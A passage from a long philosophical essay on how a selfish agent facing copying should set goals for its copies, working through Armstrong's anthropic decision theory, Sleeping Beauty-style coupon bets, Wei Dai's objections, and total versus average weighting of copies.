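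Armstrong supports this with an old puzzle about memory. A student pays a library fine, a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers being the lawyer but has forgotten her youth. If memory makes people identical, then the student is the lawyer, the lawyer is the old woman, and the old woman isn't the student, which can't all be true. Armstrong avoids the contradiction by considering whom each person values instead. The student and the lawyer value all their later selves, while the old woman values only herself and the lawyer. This may be inelegant, but it is consistent because people can value whomever they like.

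Evolution might explain why identity seems to be more than this. Genes do better if their carrier looks after its own future body, which it can influence more than any other. In ordinary life, physical continuity, memory, influence over the future and strong concern always connect a person to just one future person, so people treat them as a single thing called the self, though copying would separate them.

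One of Armstrong's readers objected that agreement about everyday cases doesn't make every way of extending a concept to new cases equally good. Two early humans might agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, then meet a penguin, which can't fly, and argue about whether it is a bird. There may be a best answer, even though they had never needed one before. In the same way, one extension of "self" to forks might be more natural than the others.

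The objection is right about what the words mean, but it is weaker against a predecessor who already knows what he wants. Someone who keeps birds because he likes to watch them fly has no reason to want a penguin, even if he agrees that it is a bird. Similarly, Al might admit that "my future self" most naturally covers the duplicate and still not care what happens to the duplicate. The natural meaning could matter more to someone who has never considered copying and is trying to work out what his selfishness commits him to.

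Nozick would have resisted Armstrong's conclusion. He accepted that people may simply have to decide which of two ships is the original, but he observed that nobody is willing to answer "Will that be me?" by simply deciding. Yet his own theory partly agrees with Armstrong's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he thought a person's conception of himself partly determines what counts as closeness. If Al regards himself as essentially a mind, a copy with a new body may continue him more closely than it would continue somebody who identifies with their own body.

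Armstrong's reversal means that *w* depends on the predecessor's goals, not on metaphysical facts, so a predecessor with *w* = 0.9 isn't mistaken. It also means that *w* may be undefined. An agent whose goal has only ever covered a single future would have to extend that goal to multiple futures before it could work out whether a rewrite was worthwhile.

### Wishes about what one will experience

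Wei Dai gives a reason why this may be hard for people in particular. Many human wishes are about what a person expects to experience, such as not feeling pain tomorrow. Updateless decision theory ranks policies by how the whole world would turn out and doesn't use such expectations. Wei Dai sees no obvious way to translate these wishes into preferences about the whole world.

In Wei Dai's example, a person will be tortured in an hour and can first make copies who won't be tortured. Should this person make as many copies as possible, so that they have less reason to expect the pain? Suppose the torture has a value of −100 and there is time to make nine copies. If the person divides their concern equally among all ten people, the torture counts for only −10, so the copies seem to bring great relief. If each of the ten has the person's full concern, as Parfit's comparison with the drug suggests,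 the torture still counts for −100, however pleasant the other nine lives are. It also counts for −100 if the person cares only about the original body.

The person's fear doesn't show which calculation is right, because people acquired it in a world where everyone had exactly one future. The choice between keeping 1 unit and giving the other copy 2 is easier. If Al thinks he is equally likely to wake up as either copy, he can expect 0.5 units on average if the copy with the choice keeps and 1 if it gives. Caring about what he will experience and weighting the copies equally therefore both favour a policy of giving. The two are more likely to conflict when the predecessor is deciding how many copies to make.

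Wei Dai regards the expectation of experience as a product of evolution that will become harmful once people can copy and merge minds. One proposal is to choose whichever translation would be most evolutionarily successful, but Wei Dai notes that what evolution favours depends on which part of reality one looks at. Another proposal is to leave oneself unchanged and change only a copy. The copy would adopt updateless decision theory before it started running and receive most of the original's resources, and the original would live an unbranching life under the copy's protection. About twelve years later, Wei Dai knew of no significant progress on the problem and had mostly stopped working on it.

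## Do selfish agents who commit in advance act like average utilitarians?

A predecessor can divide its self-concern between its copies or care fully about each one. This difference matters more when chance decides how many copies there will be. A predecessor who cares fully about each copy has twice as much at stake in a future with two copies as in a future with one, while one who divides its concern cares no more about the first future than the second. Armstrong worked out how such attitudes affect betting, using a case with no predecessor.

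### A bet on the number of agents

A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one agent, in Room 1. On tails, it creates two identical agents, in Rooms 1 and 2. The agents know how the machine works, but not how the coin landed or which room they are in. A bookmaker offers each agent a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The problem is to find the highest price *x* that an agent should pay, assuming that every extra pound is worth the same to her. Sleeping Beauty can face the same bet, except that she already exists on Sunday, and the two agents after tails are herself on Monday and herself on Tuesday.

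It seems natural to start by asking how likely tails is, but philosophers disagree about this. *Halfers* answer 1/2. Somebody was going to wake up however the coin landed, so they hold that waking up is no evidence either way. *Thirders* answer 2/3. They point out that an agent who wakes up could be alone in Room 1 after heads, in Room 1 after tails, or in Room 2 after tails. She can't tell these situations apart, so they treat them as equally likely, and two of the three go with tails. (Heads then has the probability of 1/3 that gives thirders their name.)

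Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter. In a million runs, the machine would create about 1.5 million agents, a million of them after tails. If every agent guessed tails, two thirds of the agents would be right, but they would be right in only half of the runs.

Even with an agreed probability, an agent's highest price depends on how much of the agents' joint result she credits to her own choice. The two agents who exist after tails are identical, so they will both buy or both refuse. Suppose she wants their total winnings to be as large as possible. On tails, buying brings in 2(1 − *x*) altogether. She could credit herself with all of it, because her copy would have refused if she had, or with only half.

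| | Takes all the credit | Takes half the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer (tails has probability 1/2) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder (tails has probability 2/3) | 4/5 | 2/3 |

A halfer who takes all the credit and a thirder who takes half will make the same bets, although they disagree about the probability that the coin landed heads. Armstrong compares their probabilities to opposing political slogans, which mean nothing if the people who shout them always act the same way.

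Armstrong therefore looks for the right decision without first choosing between halfers and thirders. His method is called *anthropic decision theory*, after anthropic reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from the fact that they exist. The agent first finds all the decisions *linked* to her own. Two agents' decisions are linked if both agents can prove that they will decide alike, even after taking the link itself into account. The agent then chooses as if she controlled all the linked decisions at once, and gives heads and tails their ordinary probabilities of 1/2 each.

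### Prices for agents who care about everyone

A total utilitarian values a world by the sum of the welfare in it. If the agents buy, one of them loses *x* on heads, and two of them gain 1 − *x* each on tails. The expected value of buying is

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive when *x* is below 2/3. The same price suits an agent who cares about nobody's welfare and will spend all the winnings on a cause, because two winning coupons pay for twice as much of it. Armstrong notes that the cause needn't be a nice one: it could be comforting sick orphans or drowning kittens.

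An average utilitarian values a world by the mean welfare of the people in it. On tails, two agents gain 1 − *x* each, so the average gain is also 1 − *x*. If nobody else exists, buying is worth

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and the highest price is 1/2. The total utilitarian bets like a thirder and the average utilitarian like a halfer, but they needn't disagree about the coin. They differ only in how much they value a second winner.

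The gap between what total and average utilitarians would pay grows with the number of copies. If the machine created *N* agents on tails, a total utilitarian would pay up to *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.99 for 99 agents, while an average utilitarian would still pay up to 1/2.

The highest price an average utilitarian will pay also depends on how many other people exist. Suppose her average includes *m* outsiders whom the bet doesn't affect. Buying then lowers the average by *x*/(1 + *m*) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *m*) on tails, so her highest price is 2(1 + *m*)/(4 + 3*m*). This is 1/2 with no outsiders, about 0.57 with one and about 0.65 with ten. As *m* grows, it approaches the total utilitarian's 2/3, because one more person hardly changes the number she divides by. An average utilitarian who averages only over her copies will pay up to 1/2 regardless of the number of outsiders.

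### A selfish agent's price

Suppose the agent cares only about her own winnings. She loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, when somebody in the other room gains the same amount, which doesn't matter to her. If she gives the coin even odds, buying is worth ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*), the same as for an average utilitarian with no outsiders to consider. Armstrong (2011) concluded in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* that selfish agents should bet as average utilitarians do and pay up to 1/2.

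This explains why Armstrong is not troubled by Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories fit the physical evidence equally well, but one implies a far larger universe, with a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher instead of one. The philosopher, a thirder, is so sure of the larger universe that he will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong thinks the story seems absurd partly because people imagine the philosopher as selfish. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, because he wins only one prize in the larger universe, however many copies win alongside him. If he is a total utilitarian, he should accept the extreme odds, because an enormous number of people will benefit if he is right.

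The even odds in the selfish calculation need a defence, since a selfish thirder would use 2/3. Armstrong's 2017 paper derives its prices from three principles. One of them, *anthropic diachronic consistency*, lets an earlier agent settle what her later copies will do in each situation they might face, but only if they share her preferences. *Anthropic Decision Theory III* gives a reason to want such consistency: anyone who can predict a change in an agent's preferences can exploit it by trading with her before and after. On Sunday, a total utilitarian Beauty wants her later selves to pay up to 2/3, and they have no reason to disagree on Monday.

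The agents made by the machine didn't exist on Sunday, so they couldn't commit in advance. Armstrong extends the argument to them using *irrelevant outside details*, the principle that agents should act the same despite any difference that doesn't affect their decisions or what they care about. We can imagine an earlier agent who shares their goals and work out what she would want them to pay. By this principle, they should pay the same amount without her. Some readers may doubt this step. In an equivalent version in Armstrong's 2011 draft, identical agents with the same preferences decide as if they were one agent controlling them all.

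Neither principle covers selfish copies, because no single agent could share the goals of both copies. For them, Armstrong needs the principle of *irrelevant inside details*. It requires agents to decide alike in two situations if both have the same possible worlds, with the same probabilities and the same number of agents in each world, and if the agents face the same linked decisions with the same utilities. If both copies buy, a selfish agent and an average utilitarian each get −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails. If both copies refuse, each kind of agent gets nothing. The selfish agent must therefore pay what the average utilitarian pays.

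A causal decision theorist can object that this comparison leaves out half of the possible outcomes. In her view, her choice has no effect on her copy's, so she must also consider the case where she buys and her copy refuses. On tails, at a price of 60p, that outcome would be worth 40p to her if she is selfish but only 20p if she is an average utilitarian, because the average would include a copy who had won nothing. The two situations then have different utilities, so the principle doesn't apply.

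The objection can change how much an agent will pay. Suppose the causal decision theorist is also a thirder. If she is selfish, buying is worth ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔(1 − *x*) to her, so she will pay up to 2/3. If she is an average utilitarian, on tails her purchase raises the average by only half her gain, so buying is worth ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ × ½(1 − *x*), and she will pay up to 1/2. At 60p, only the selfish agent buys.

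Causal decision theory gives the same prices as Armstrong's theory for both kinds of utilitarian if they are thirders. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that if an agent's choice is tied only to the choices of exact copies, the policy that looks best in advance is compatible with causal decision theory and thirder beliefs. But the result concerns copies who are all trying to increase the same utility, which selfish copies are not, so it gives a selfish thirder no reason to lower her price from 2/3 to 1/2.

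### Is the comparison sound?

A LessWrong user called Manfred tested the selfish and average utilitarian answers on a game with ten players. A coordinator tosses a coin and picks players at random to be deciders, one on heads and nine on tails. The deciders don't know how the coin landed. If they say "yea", each gets $100 on heads or $1,000 on tails. If they say "nay", each gets $700 either way. Before anyone is picked, a selfish player has a 10% chance of being a decider on heads and a 90% chance on tails, so a policy of saying "yea" is worth

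½ × 0.1 × $100 + ½ × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455,

while a policy of saying "nay" is worth $350.

Manfred thought that the matching altruistic game gave $550 for "yea" and $700 for "nay", which would have reversed the decision. Armstrong replied that these figures describe someone who cares about one overall result, not about the players' average. With "yea", the ten players receive a total of $100 on heads and $9,000 on tails, for an average of ½ × ($100 + $9,000)/10 = $455 each. With "nay", the average is $350. Manfred accepted the correction. The example shows that selfish agents who commit in advance and average utilitarians value a choice equally when everyone plans before knowing their role and the number of people is fixed.

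Manfred's next objection showed a gap in the principle Armstrong had used. Suppose the machine tosses the coin twice. It creates one agent after each of tails-heads, tails-tails and heads-heads, and none after heads-tails. As before, one possible agent has a losing coupon and two have winning ones. But an average utilitarian would now pay up to 2/3, because each winner is alone in her world and her contribution to the average is no longer halved. As first worded, the principle didn't rule out treating this case like the original one, so Armstrong added the requirement that the two situations have the same worlds, with the same number of people in each.

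### What happens when she learns her room?

Wei Dai raised a different problem. Suppose somebody tells a selfish agent that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays £1 on *heads*. How much should she pay?

Armstrong first works out what she would commit to before learning her room. If the coin landed heads, she is certainly in Room 1 and gains 1 − *x*. If it landed tails, she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where the commitment costs her nothing, so her expected loss is only *x*/2. The commitment is worth

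½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*/2) = ½(1 − 3*x*/2),

so she would agree to pay up to 2/3.

Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she can no longer avoid the loss by being in Room 2. Buying is now worth ½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*), so she will pay only up to 1/2. At 60p, she would have committed to buying before learning her room, but she refuses if she decides afterwards. Armstrong explains that, besides giving her information, learning her room changes her utility on tails from the average for the two rooms to that of the person in Room 1 alone. An average utilitarian still cares about both rooms after learning which is hers, so her price stays at 2/3.

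The gap also depends on leaving the coin at even odds. Somebody would have woken up in Room 1 whichever way it landed, so the room being occupied is no evidence of the result. But the agent could ask how likely *she* was to be there. The probability was 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so a halfer who updated in the ordinary way would now consider heads twice as likely as tails and pay up to 2/3, as she had planned. Armstrong's selfish agent stops caring about Room 2 but doesn't adjust the odds in this way.

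Wei Dai objected that someone could exploit such an agent for a certain loss. A bookmaker could do it as follows, using only prices that she considers fair at the time.

1. Before she learns her room, the bookmaker gives her 50p for a promise to pay £1 if the coin landed tails.
2. She also pays 12.5p for a ticket that pays 50p if she is in Room 2, which has a probability of ¼ by her reckoning.
3. After she learns her room, she pays to cancel the promise. This costs 50p in Room 1, where she still thinks the coin has even odds, and £1 in Room 2, where she knows it landed tails.

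She loses 12.5p in either room. In Room 1, she has received 50p and paid 12.5p and 50p. In Room 2, she has received two payments of 50p and paid 12.5p and £1. The scheme would fail at the last step if she kept to her commitments, because in advance she would have agreed to pay only up to 1/3 in Room 1 to cancel the promise. Armstrong accepts that a selfish agent who breaks her commitments may be exploited in this way.

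The bookmaker's profit gives her a reason to commit herself before she learns her room, but less reason to honour a commitment she never made. A selfish agent who wakes up already knowing that she is in Room 1 has had no chance to sell the promise or buy the ticket, and the bookmaker can't guarantee that she loses by offering her one fair bet.

Wei Dai also thought the 2011 rule failed in a case without any copying. Suppose someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them how it landed and the other one the opposite. Intuitively, someone who hears "heads" should pay almost 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong replied that an average utilitarian would do so. If everyone who hears "heads" buys a ticket for *x* dollars, one person loses *x* on tails and 99 people each gain 1 − *x* on heads, so buying is worthwhile at any price below 99 cents.

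But Wei Dai had understood the rule to mean that a selfish agent averages only over the people she might be. If she has heard "heads", she can't be anyone who heard "tails", so she averages only over the people who also heard "heads". For them, buying loses an average of *x* if the coin landed tails and gains 1 − *x* if it landed heads, so she would pay only up to 50 cents. She would never adjust her odds unless her evidence ruled out a whole world. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens somewhere, she would never adjust them at all. Armstrong's preliminary answer was that she would also have to consider how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when the coin really lands heads. The two continued the discussion in private.

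Planning in advance gives the intuitive answer. Before anyone is told anything, each selfish person has a 99% chance of hearing "heads" if it is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A policy of buying on hearing "heads" is worth ½ × 0.99(1 − *x*) − ½ × 0.01*x*, which is positive when *x* is below 99 cents. People go wrong if they narrow their concern after the evidence arrives but leave the odds unchanged, and the agent in Room 1 makes the same mistake.

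Adam and Eve provide an extreme version of the Room 1 case. They have a 50% chance of producing 10²⁴ descendants and otherwise will have none. One coupon pays each of them £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays each of them £1 if they do. If they are selfish, know who they are and have made no earlier commitment, they value the coupons equally. In his 2011 draft, Armstrong instead imagines that everyone is born fully rational but not knowing who they are, and can make commitments before they find out. Committing to take the first coupon if they turn out to be Adam or Eve is worth £½, because everyone in a world without descendants is one of the two. Committing to take the second is worth only £1/(2 + 10²⁴), because almost everyone in a world with descendants is someone else. An average utilitarian would rank the coupons in the same way.

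### Two kinds of selfishness

In 2014, a LessWrong user called Beluga argued that selfish agents should pay up to 2/3 for the original coupon on tails. Beluga imagined that each of the two rooms already contains a gnome when the machine tosses the coin. Here, if the coin lands heads, the machine puts the single agent in one of the rooms at random. A gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its room. A human is certain to appear there on tails but has only a 1/2 chance of appearing there on heads, so a gnome who sees one should think tails twice as likely as heads and advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. Even halfers can accept this reasoning as an ordinary use of evidence, because the gnome has existed all along.

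Used carelessly, the same method gives wrong answers for utilitarians. A gnome that put the probability of tails at 2/3 and also took credit for both purchases would advise total utilitarians to pay up to 4/5. Beluga recognised this as double counting. Another user, lackofcheese, refined the argument by giving the gnome a fixed goal from the start, to increase the money in its own room. Before the toss, there is a probability of ¼ that the coin will land heads and the room will stay empty, ¼ that it will land heads and a human will appear there, and ½ that it will land tails. A policy of buying is therefore worth

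¼ × 0 + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

which is positive up to 2/3.

Armstrong at first suspected that the result came from the extra gnome in the empty room. If the number of gnomes also depended on the coin, so that each gnome was sure to see a human, the price would fall to 1/2. Beluga answered that such gnomes would be in the same position as the humans, so the humans could learn nothing from them. Armstrong later accepted the refined argument as sound and found that it worked without gnomes.

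If the coin lands tails, the machine creates two people, Jack and Roger. If it lands heads, the machine creates only one of them, with equal probability. Suppose Jack is indifferent to worlds in which he doesn't exist. The probability is ¼ that the coin lands heads and only Roger exists, ¼ that it lands heads and only Jack exists, and ½ that it lands tails and both exist. The case where only Roger exists doesn't affect Jack's decision. These are the numbers from lackofcheese's calculation, so Jack pays up to 2/3.

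But Jack and Roger are exact copies who differ only in name, so Jack might see no real difference between a heads world that contains him and one that contains Roger. If he cares about Roger as he would about himself, buying costs him *x* on heads whichever of them exists, and he pays up to 1/2.

Armstrong decided that each calculation describes a possible kind of selfishness. The 2017 paper calls Jack *physically selfish* if he ignores worlds without him, and *psychologically selfish* if he also cares about an identical stand-in. The table gives Jack's utility for each kind of selfishness, depending on who is in Room 1.

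| Coin and decision | Physically selfish, Jack in Room 1 | Physically selfish, Roger in Room 1 | Psychologically selfish, Jack in Room 1 | Psychologically selfish, Roger in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, buy | −*x* | 0 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, buy | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Tails, refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two views disagree only about a heads world in which Roger exists and buys the coupon. The physically selfish Jack doesn't mind Roger's loss, so the coupon looks cheaper to him. The difference would also matter if a teleporter scanned a traveller, built a copy elsewhere and destroyed the original, because a physically selfish traveller might refuse to use it, while a psychologically selfish one would use it willingly.

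Lackofcheese still thought something was wrong with the lower price. Suppose Jack averages over everyone he might be. Before he learns his name, he will pay up to 1/2. After learning that he is Jack, he leaves out the world that contains only Roger, so buying is worth ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*), and he will pay up to 2/3. He would also pay up to 2/3 if he learned that he was Roger. It seems foolish for him to refuse a coupon at 60p because he doesn't yet know his name, when he would buy it after learning either name.

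Armstrong answered that this agent mixes the two kinds of selfishness. The agent averages like a psychologically selfish agent, but when he hears his name he ignores the worlds without him, as a physically selfish agent would. No single ranking of worlds allows both. A consistently psychologically selfish Jack would still care about the loss in a heads world that contained only Roger, and his price would stay at 1/2 after he learned his name.

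In the Room 1 case, the psychologically selfish agent has a problem but the physically selfish agent doesn't. Suppose Jack is physically selfish. Before learning his room, he has a ¼ chance of existing after heads, in which case he would be in Room 1, and a ¼ chance of being in Room 1 after tails. Committing to buy the ticket on heads is worth ¼(1 − *x*) + ¼(−*x*), so he would pay up to 1/2. He will pay the same after learning that he is in Room 1, because heads and tails are still equally likely. If commitments are impossible, this consistency counts in favour of physical selfishness, at least for agents whose existence depends on the coin.

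### Dividing one unit of concern

A psychologically selfish agent bets like an average utilitarian because she divides one unit of self-concern among all the copies that exist. The only copy gets the whole unit after heads, but each of the two copies gets half after tails, so buying is then worth ½(1 − *x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = 1 − *x*. An average utilitarian gets the same result by dividing the total by the number of people.

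Memory provides one reason to count this way. Armstrong imagines that Sleeping Beauty takes her winnings in chocolate and eats it at once. The drug erases Monday's memories, so if the coin lands tails, she will remember only one of the two treats a week later. If she values the memory of pleasure, the forgotten one adds nothing. In the 2014 discussion, Armstrong also imagined someone whose mind runs identically on several computers at once. The number of computers changes from moment to moment, but she can't detect it. Averaging gives the natural answer that she shouldn't pay for extra computers while she eats chocolate, or for fewer while she stubs her toe. Lackofcheese agreed that this was a difficult case but thought that she should pay for more if the runs were distinguishable.

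Averages and totals lead to different choices only if the number of copies can vary. If the machine created two agents whichever way the coin landed, buying would be worth ½ × 2(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) to a total utilitarian and half as much to an average utilitarian. Both would pay up to 1/2, because dividing every outcome by two doesn't change which is best. Wei Dai's example also has two copies whatever happens, so copies would give just as readily if they maximised their average pleasure as if they maximised the total.

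Now suppose that the researchers will duplicate Al only if a coin lands tails, and will then offer the coupon to each man who wakes up. Al exists however the coin lands, so there are no outcomes he would ignore because he isn't in them. If he divides his concern equally between any copies, he wants them to pay up to 1/2. He also wants this if he cares only about the man in his own bed, who loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails. But if he gives each copy all of his usual concern, as Parfit's view of division allows, he values tails at 2(1 − *x*) and wants them to pay up to 2/3, as a total utilitarian would. Whether a selfish predecessor acts like an average utilitarian therefore depends on whether the weights he gives his copies still add up to one when there are more of them.

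If Al divides his concern equally among his copies, giving them the goal of raising their total welfare suits him as long as he knows how many there will be. When a coin decides the number, copies with that goal who follow anthropic decision theory would buy the coupon at 60p, a policy that Al values at 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. He should instead give them the goal of raising their average welfare, so that they refuse any price above 50p.

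## Should the new goals cover only the copies, or everyone?

Besides a total or an average, Al could give his copies several other goals, one of which reaches well beyond the copies themselves.

| Goal for the copies | Selfish predecessor who would choose it |
|---|---|
| A fixed weighted sum over named copies | One who knows which copies there will be and how much it cares about each |
| The sum over all copies | One who gives every copy all of its usual self-concern |
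| The average over all copies | One who divides its usual self-concern equally, however many copies there are |
| A sum or average that includes copies of copies | One who cares about its successors however many forks lie between them |
| A sum or average over everyone | None, unless it already cares about strangers or gets something in return |

With any of these goals, the copies would rank outcomes in the same order and stop being rivals. Avoiding rivalry therefore gives a predecessor no reason to prefer one of these goals to another. It has to choose between them using its own selfish goal.

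### Weights that don't change

If Al cares 0.6 about the man in his bed and 0.4 about the duplicate, he can give both men the goal of maximising

0.6 × (welfare of the man in Al's bed) + 0.4 × (welfare of the duplicate).

This ranks outcomes exactly as he does, and updateless decision theory allows it. Wei Dai has pointed out that an updateless agent needn't value its copies equally, as long as the weights never change, whatever the agent observes.

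The condition rules out the similar-sounding goal "0.6 for me and 0.4 for the other copy", because each man's weights would then depend on the number he reads on his door. Suppose Al cares equally about both men but gives them this goal because he thinks a slight bias towards oneself is harmless. One copy can then keep 1 unit or give the other 1.2. He values keeping at 0.6 and giving at 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so he keeps. Al would have valued keeping at 0.5 and giving at 0.6. The copies would still cooperate, but only if the gift was worth more than one and a half times what the giver lost.

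In a comment on Skalse's *Two agents can have the same source code*, a LessWrong user called cousin_it suggested a possible source of fixed weights. A very smart agent would change its goals when first switched on, before observing anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of all its copies' selfish goals, with each copy weighted by the agent's prior chance of being that copy. For example, if somebody starts the same program in one red room and three blue rooms, and the program has no reason to think it is more likely to be in one room than another, each copy gets a weight of 0.25.

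Al would accept these weights only if he cared about each man in proportion to the chances. On the bodily view of identity, he cares only about the man in his bed. But each man who wakes up should think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate, so weights based on those chances would give the duplicate half of Al's concern. The proposal suits a newly started program better, because it has no earlier self that favoured one copy.

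The prior is in dispute if chance decides how many copies there will be. Suppose a machine creates one agent on heads and two on tails. A halfer gives the agent on heads a prior of 1/2 and each agent on tails 1/4, while a thirder gives all three 1/3. The halfer's weights give the two agents on tails the same total weight as the one on heads, as averaging does, while the thirder's weights count every agent equally, as adding does. So an agent that takes its weights from its prior chooses between averaging and adding when it chooses its prior.

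Skalse objected that the argument would apply to any agents with different preferences, since they all have an incentive to cooperate if enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict. Sharing a goal might be a way to enforce it with few resources. By the same reasoning, we should rarely find two very intelligent agents with different goals. Cousin_it answered that copies are a special case. They reason identically until their observations differ, so merging their goals barely counts as a trade, whereas nobody yet knew how to formalise such a deal between agents with different code.

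Whatever one copy decides at the start, the others decide too, so none of them has to persuade the rest. A stranger can refuse to adopt the new goal, or can accept the benefits of others adopting it and keep his old one. This difference matters for whom the new goal should cover.

Chris van Merwijk raised practical objections. An agent might not know that it had copies. It might need an external device to reprogram itself, and would then have to make observations first. It might also need a different architecture. Two human sociopaths, for example, couldn't adopt a weighted average of their goals without large changes to their brains. Cousin_it replied that the proposal was mostly about idealised updateless agents, not humans.

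### When the agent decides how many copies to make

So far, the number of copies has been fixed or left to chance. An agent that can copy itself may also choose the number, and then maximizing a sum can lead to very different choices than maximizing an average.

Suppose Al has 12 units of resources to share equally among *n* copies, and each copy's welfare is the square root of its share. Each copy has a welfare of √(12/*n*), so the total is *n*√(12/*n*) = √(12*n*).

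| Number of copies | Share of each | Welfare of each, and average | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Someone who maximises average welfare will have only one copy, while someone who maximises total welfare will keep making more because the total keeps rising. With 1,200 copies, the total reaches 120, although each copy has a welfare of only 0.1.

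In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi treats the sum and the mean of people's utilities as interchangeable for most purposes, but not for analysing population policies. An agent that decides how often to copy itself is setting a population policy.

The total would eventually stop rising if each copy needed resources just to run. If each copy uses 1 unit before it gets any benefit, its welfare is √(12/*n* − 1) and the total is √(12*n* − *n*²), which is highest at six copies. Each of the six has a welfare of 1, compared with about 3.3 for a single copy. An agent that maximises the average will still have only one copy.

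A predecessor who gives every copy its full self-concern should want the six, and one who divides its concern among the copies should want the one. Ordinary selfishness doesn't clearly favour either approach, but people already face a similar choice about how long to live. Moreno, in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, argues that prudence has the same structure as population ethics, because both compare groups that can differ in size as well as welfare, whether they are groups of people or of stages in one person's life. Suppose somebody can have 40 more years at a welfare of 9 or 60 more years at a welfare of 7. The longer life has the higher total, 420 against 360, but the lower average. Someone who prefers it is adding up welfare over time, and might see no reason to stop adding when the extra years belong to copies who live side by side. But this is only an analogy, and a person could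 consistently add up welfare over the years of a life and average it over copies.

Suffering creates a problem for the average. If Al's only copy has a welfare of −100, he could raise the average to −99.02 by reducing that copy's welfare to −101 and making 99 more copies, each with a welfare of −99. If this horrifies Al, he doesn't divide his concern in the way an average requires, even if an average gives him the bets he wants.

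A goal could also count only the best-off copy. Kosoy mentions this in a reply under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* as one way to reconcile human values with her own theory, but she dislikes the idea. An agent with this goal would give all 12 units to one copy. The goal would suit a predecessor who wished only that at least one copy do well, which resembles the weaker of Lewis's two wishes.

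### Copies of copies

Suppose Al writes a goal that names only the man in his bed and the duplicate, and a month later a machine copies the duplicate. The new copy inherits a goal that doesn't cover him. He will work for the other two and neglect himself, and they will neglect him too.

A selfish Al should let the goal cover copies of copies, unless he cares about something that each fork reduces, such as the number of memories he shares with a successor. If he cares about the duplicate because the duplicate will have his memories and character, he has the same reason to care about a later copy, who will also have them.

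The phrase "me and every copy made from me" would include the newcomer when the duplicate used it, but not when the man in Al's bed did, so the two men would disagree again. Al could avoid this by referring to a fixed point in the past, for example with "everyone who descends from Al as he was on the evening before the first fork".

Al must then decide how to weight the descendants. Suppose the man in Al's bed is never copied, but the duplicate becomes ten men. If Al weights all eleven equally, the duplicate's side gets ten elevenths of his concern. Or he could give half to each side of the first fork, so the man in his bed has a weight of 0.5 and each of the ten others has 0.05. With 12 units to share and the square-root rule from before, equal weights give each man about 1.1 units. The unequal weights give about 10.9 units to the man in Al's bed and about 0.1 to each of the others. The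 ten would get much less only because of the order in which a machine happened to copy them, since eleven men made in a single fork would all have had the same weight. Equal weights seem closer to what an evenly concerned predecessor wants, but they let later forks reduce the share that goes to the man in his bed.

How we count people can affect who gets what even before a fork. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, six people are about to share a pie when one announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's account of identity, those hundred people are already sitting in her chair, because they share all their stages so far. A first slice is worth 32 units of welfare and each further slice is worth half as much as the one before, so all six slices are worth 63 to one person. If everyone gets one slice, total welfare is 105 × 32 = 3,360. If she gets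 the whole pie, a hundred people enjoy it, and the total is 100 × 63 = 6,300. The average also rises, from 32 to 60. The paper presents this as an apparently unacceptable result of combining Lewis's way of counting people with the aim of maximising welfare.

One could reject the result by counting her as one person until the doctors divide her. But anyone who writes a goal that covers everyone must settle such questions about other people's forks as well as his own. If the five others cared only about themselves and their own copies, they would eat their slices.

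### Freezing values or rewinding them

One possible route from selfishness to concern for everyone starts from how an agent became selfish. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs for a selfish agent. Only the design whose goal contains a fixed description of the agent is reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would not want to change its goal. Agents that value only their own perceptions, or whose concern narrows with each observation, refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although beforehand they would have wanted to be agents who pay.

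Humans can't have begun with a fixed description, because nobody is born with a detailed account of himself in his brain. Wei Dai suggests that if people are selfish, they either have one of the other designs or once had one and have since given themselves a fixed goal.

An agent whose concern has narrowed could return to caring about everyone. Suppose eight agents start out alike, and each sees a different sequence of three red or blue lights. At first, each agent cares about all eight. After one light it cares about four, after two lights about two, and after three lights only about itself. If it freezes its values after the second light, it will always care about two agents. If it waits until after the third and then returns to the values it had before the first, it will stop being selfish and care about all eight again.

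If Al is built this way, his goal on the evening before the fork supports freezing, which would keep him caring only about the two men who will wake up. Rewinding would make him care about strangers too, and he would have to give up some of what he now wants for his copies.

Wei Dai takes rewinding seriously because humans judge a change to their values not only by whether it would serve their current values, but also by what Wei Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy". Someone might also keep a seemingly irrational decision theory to avoid becoming too alien. These are possible reasons for a human to do something other than freeze, but they don't follow from a selfish goal.

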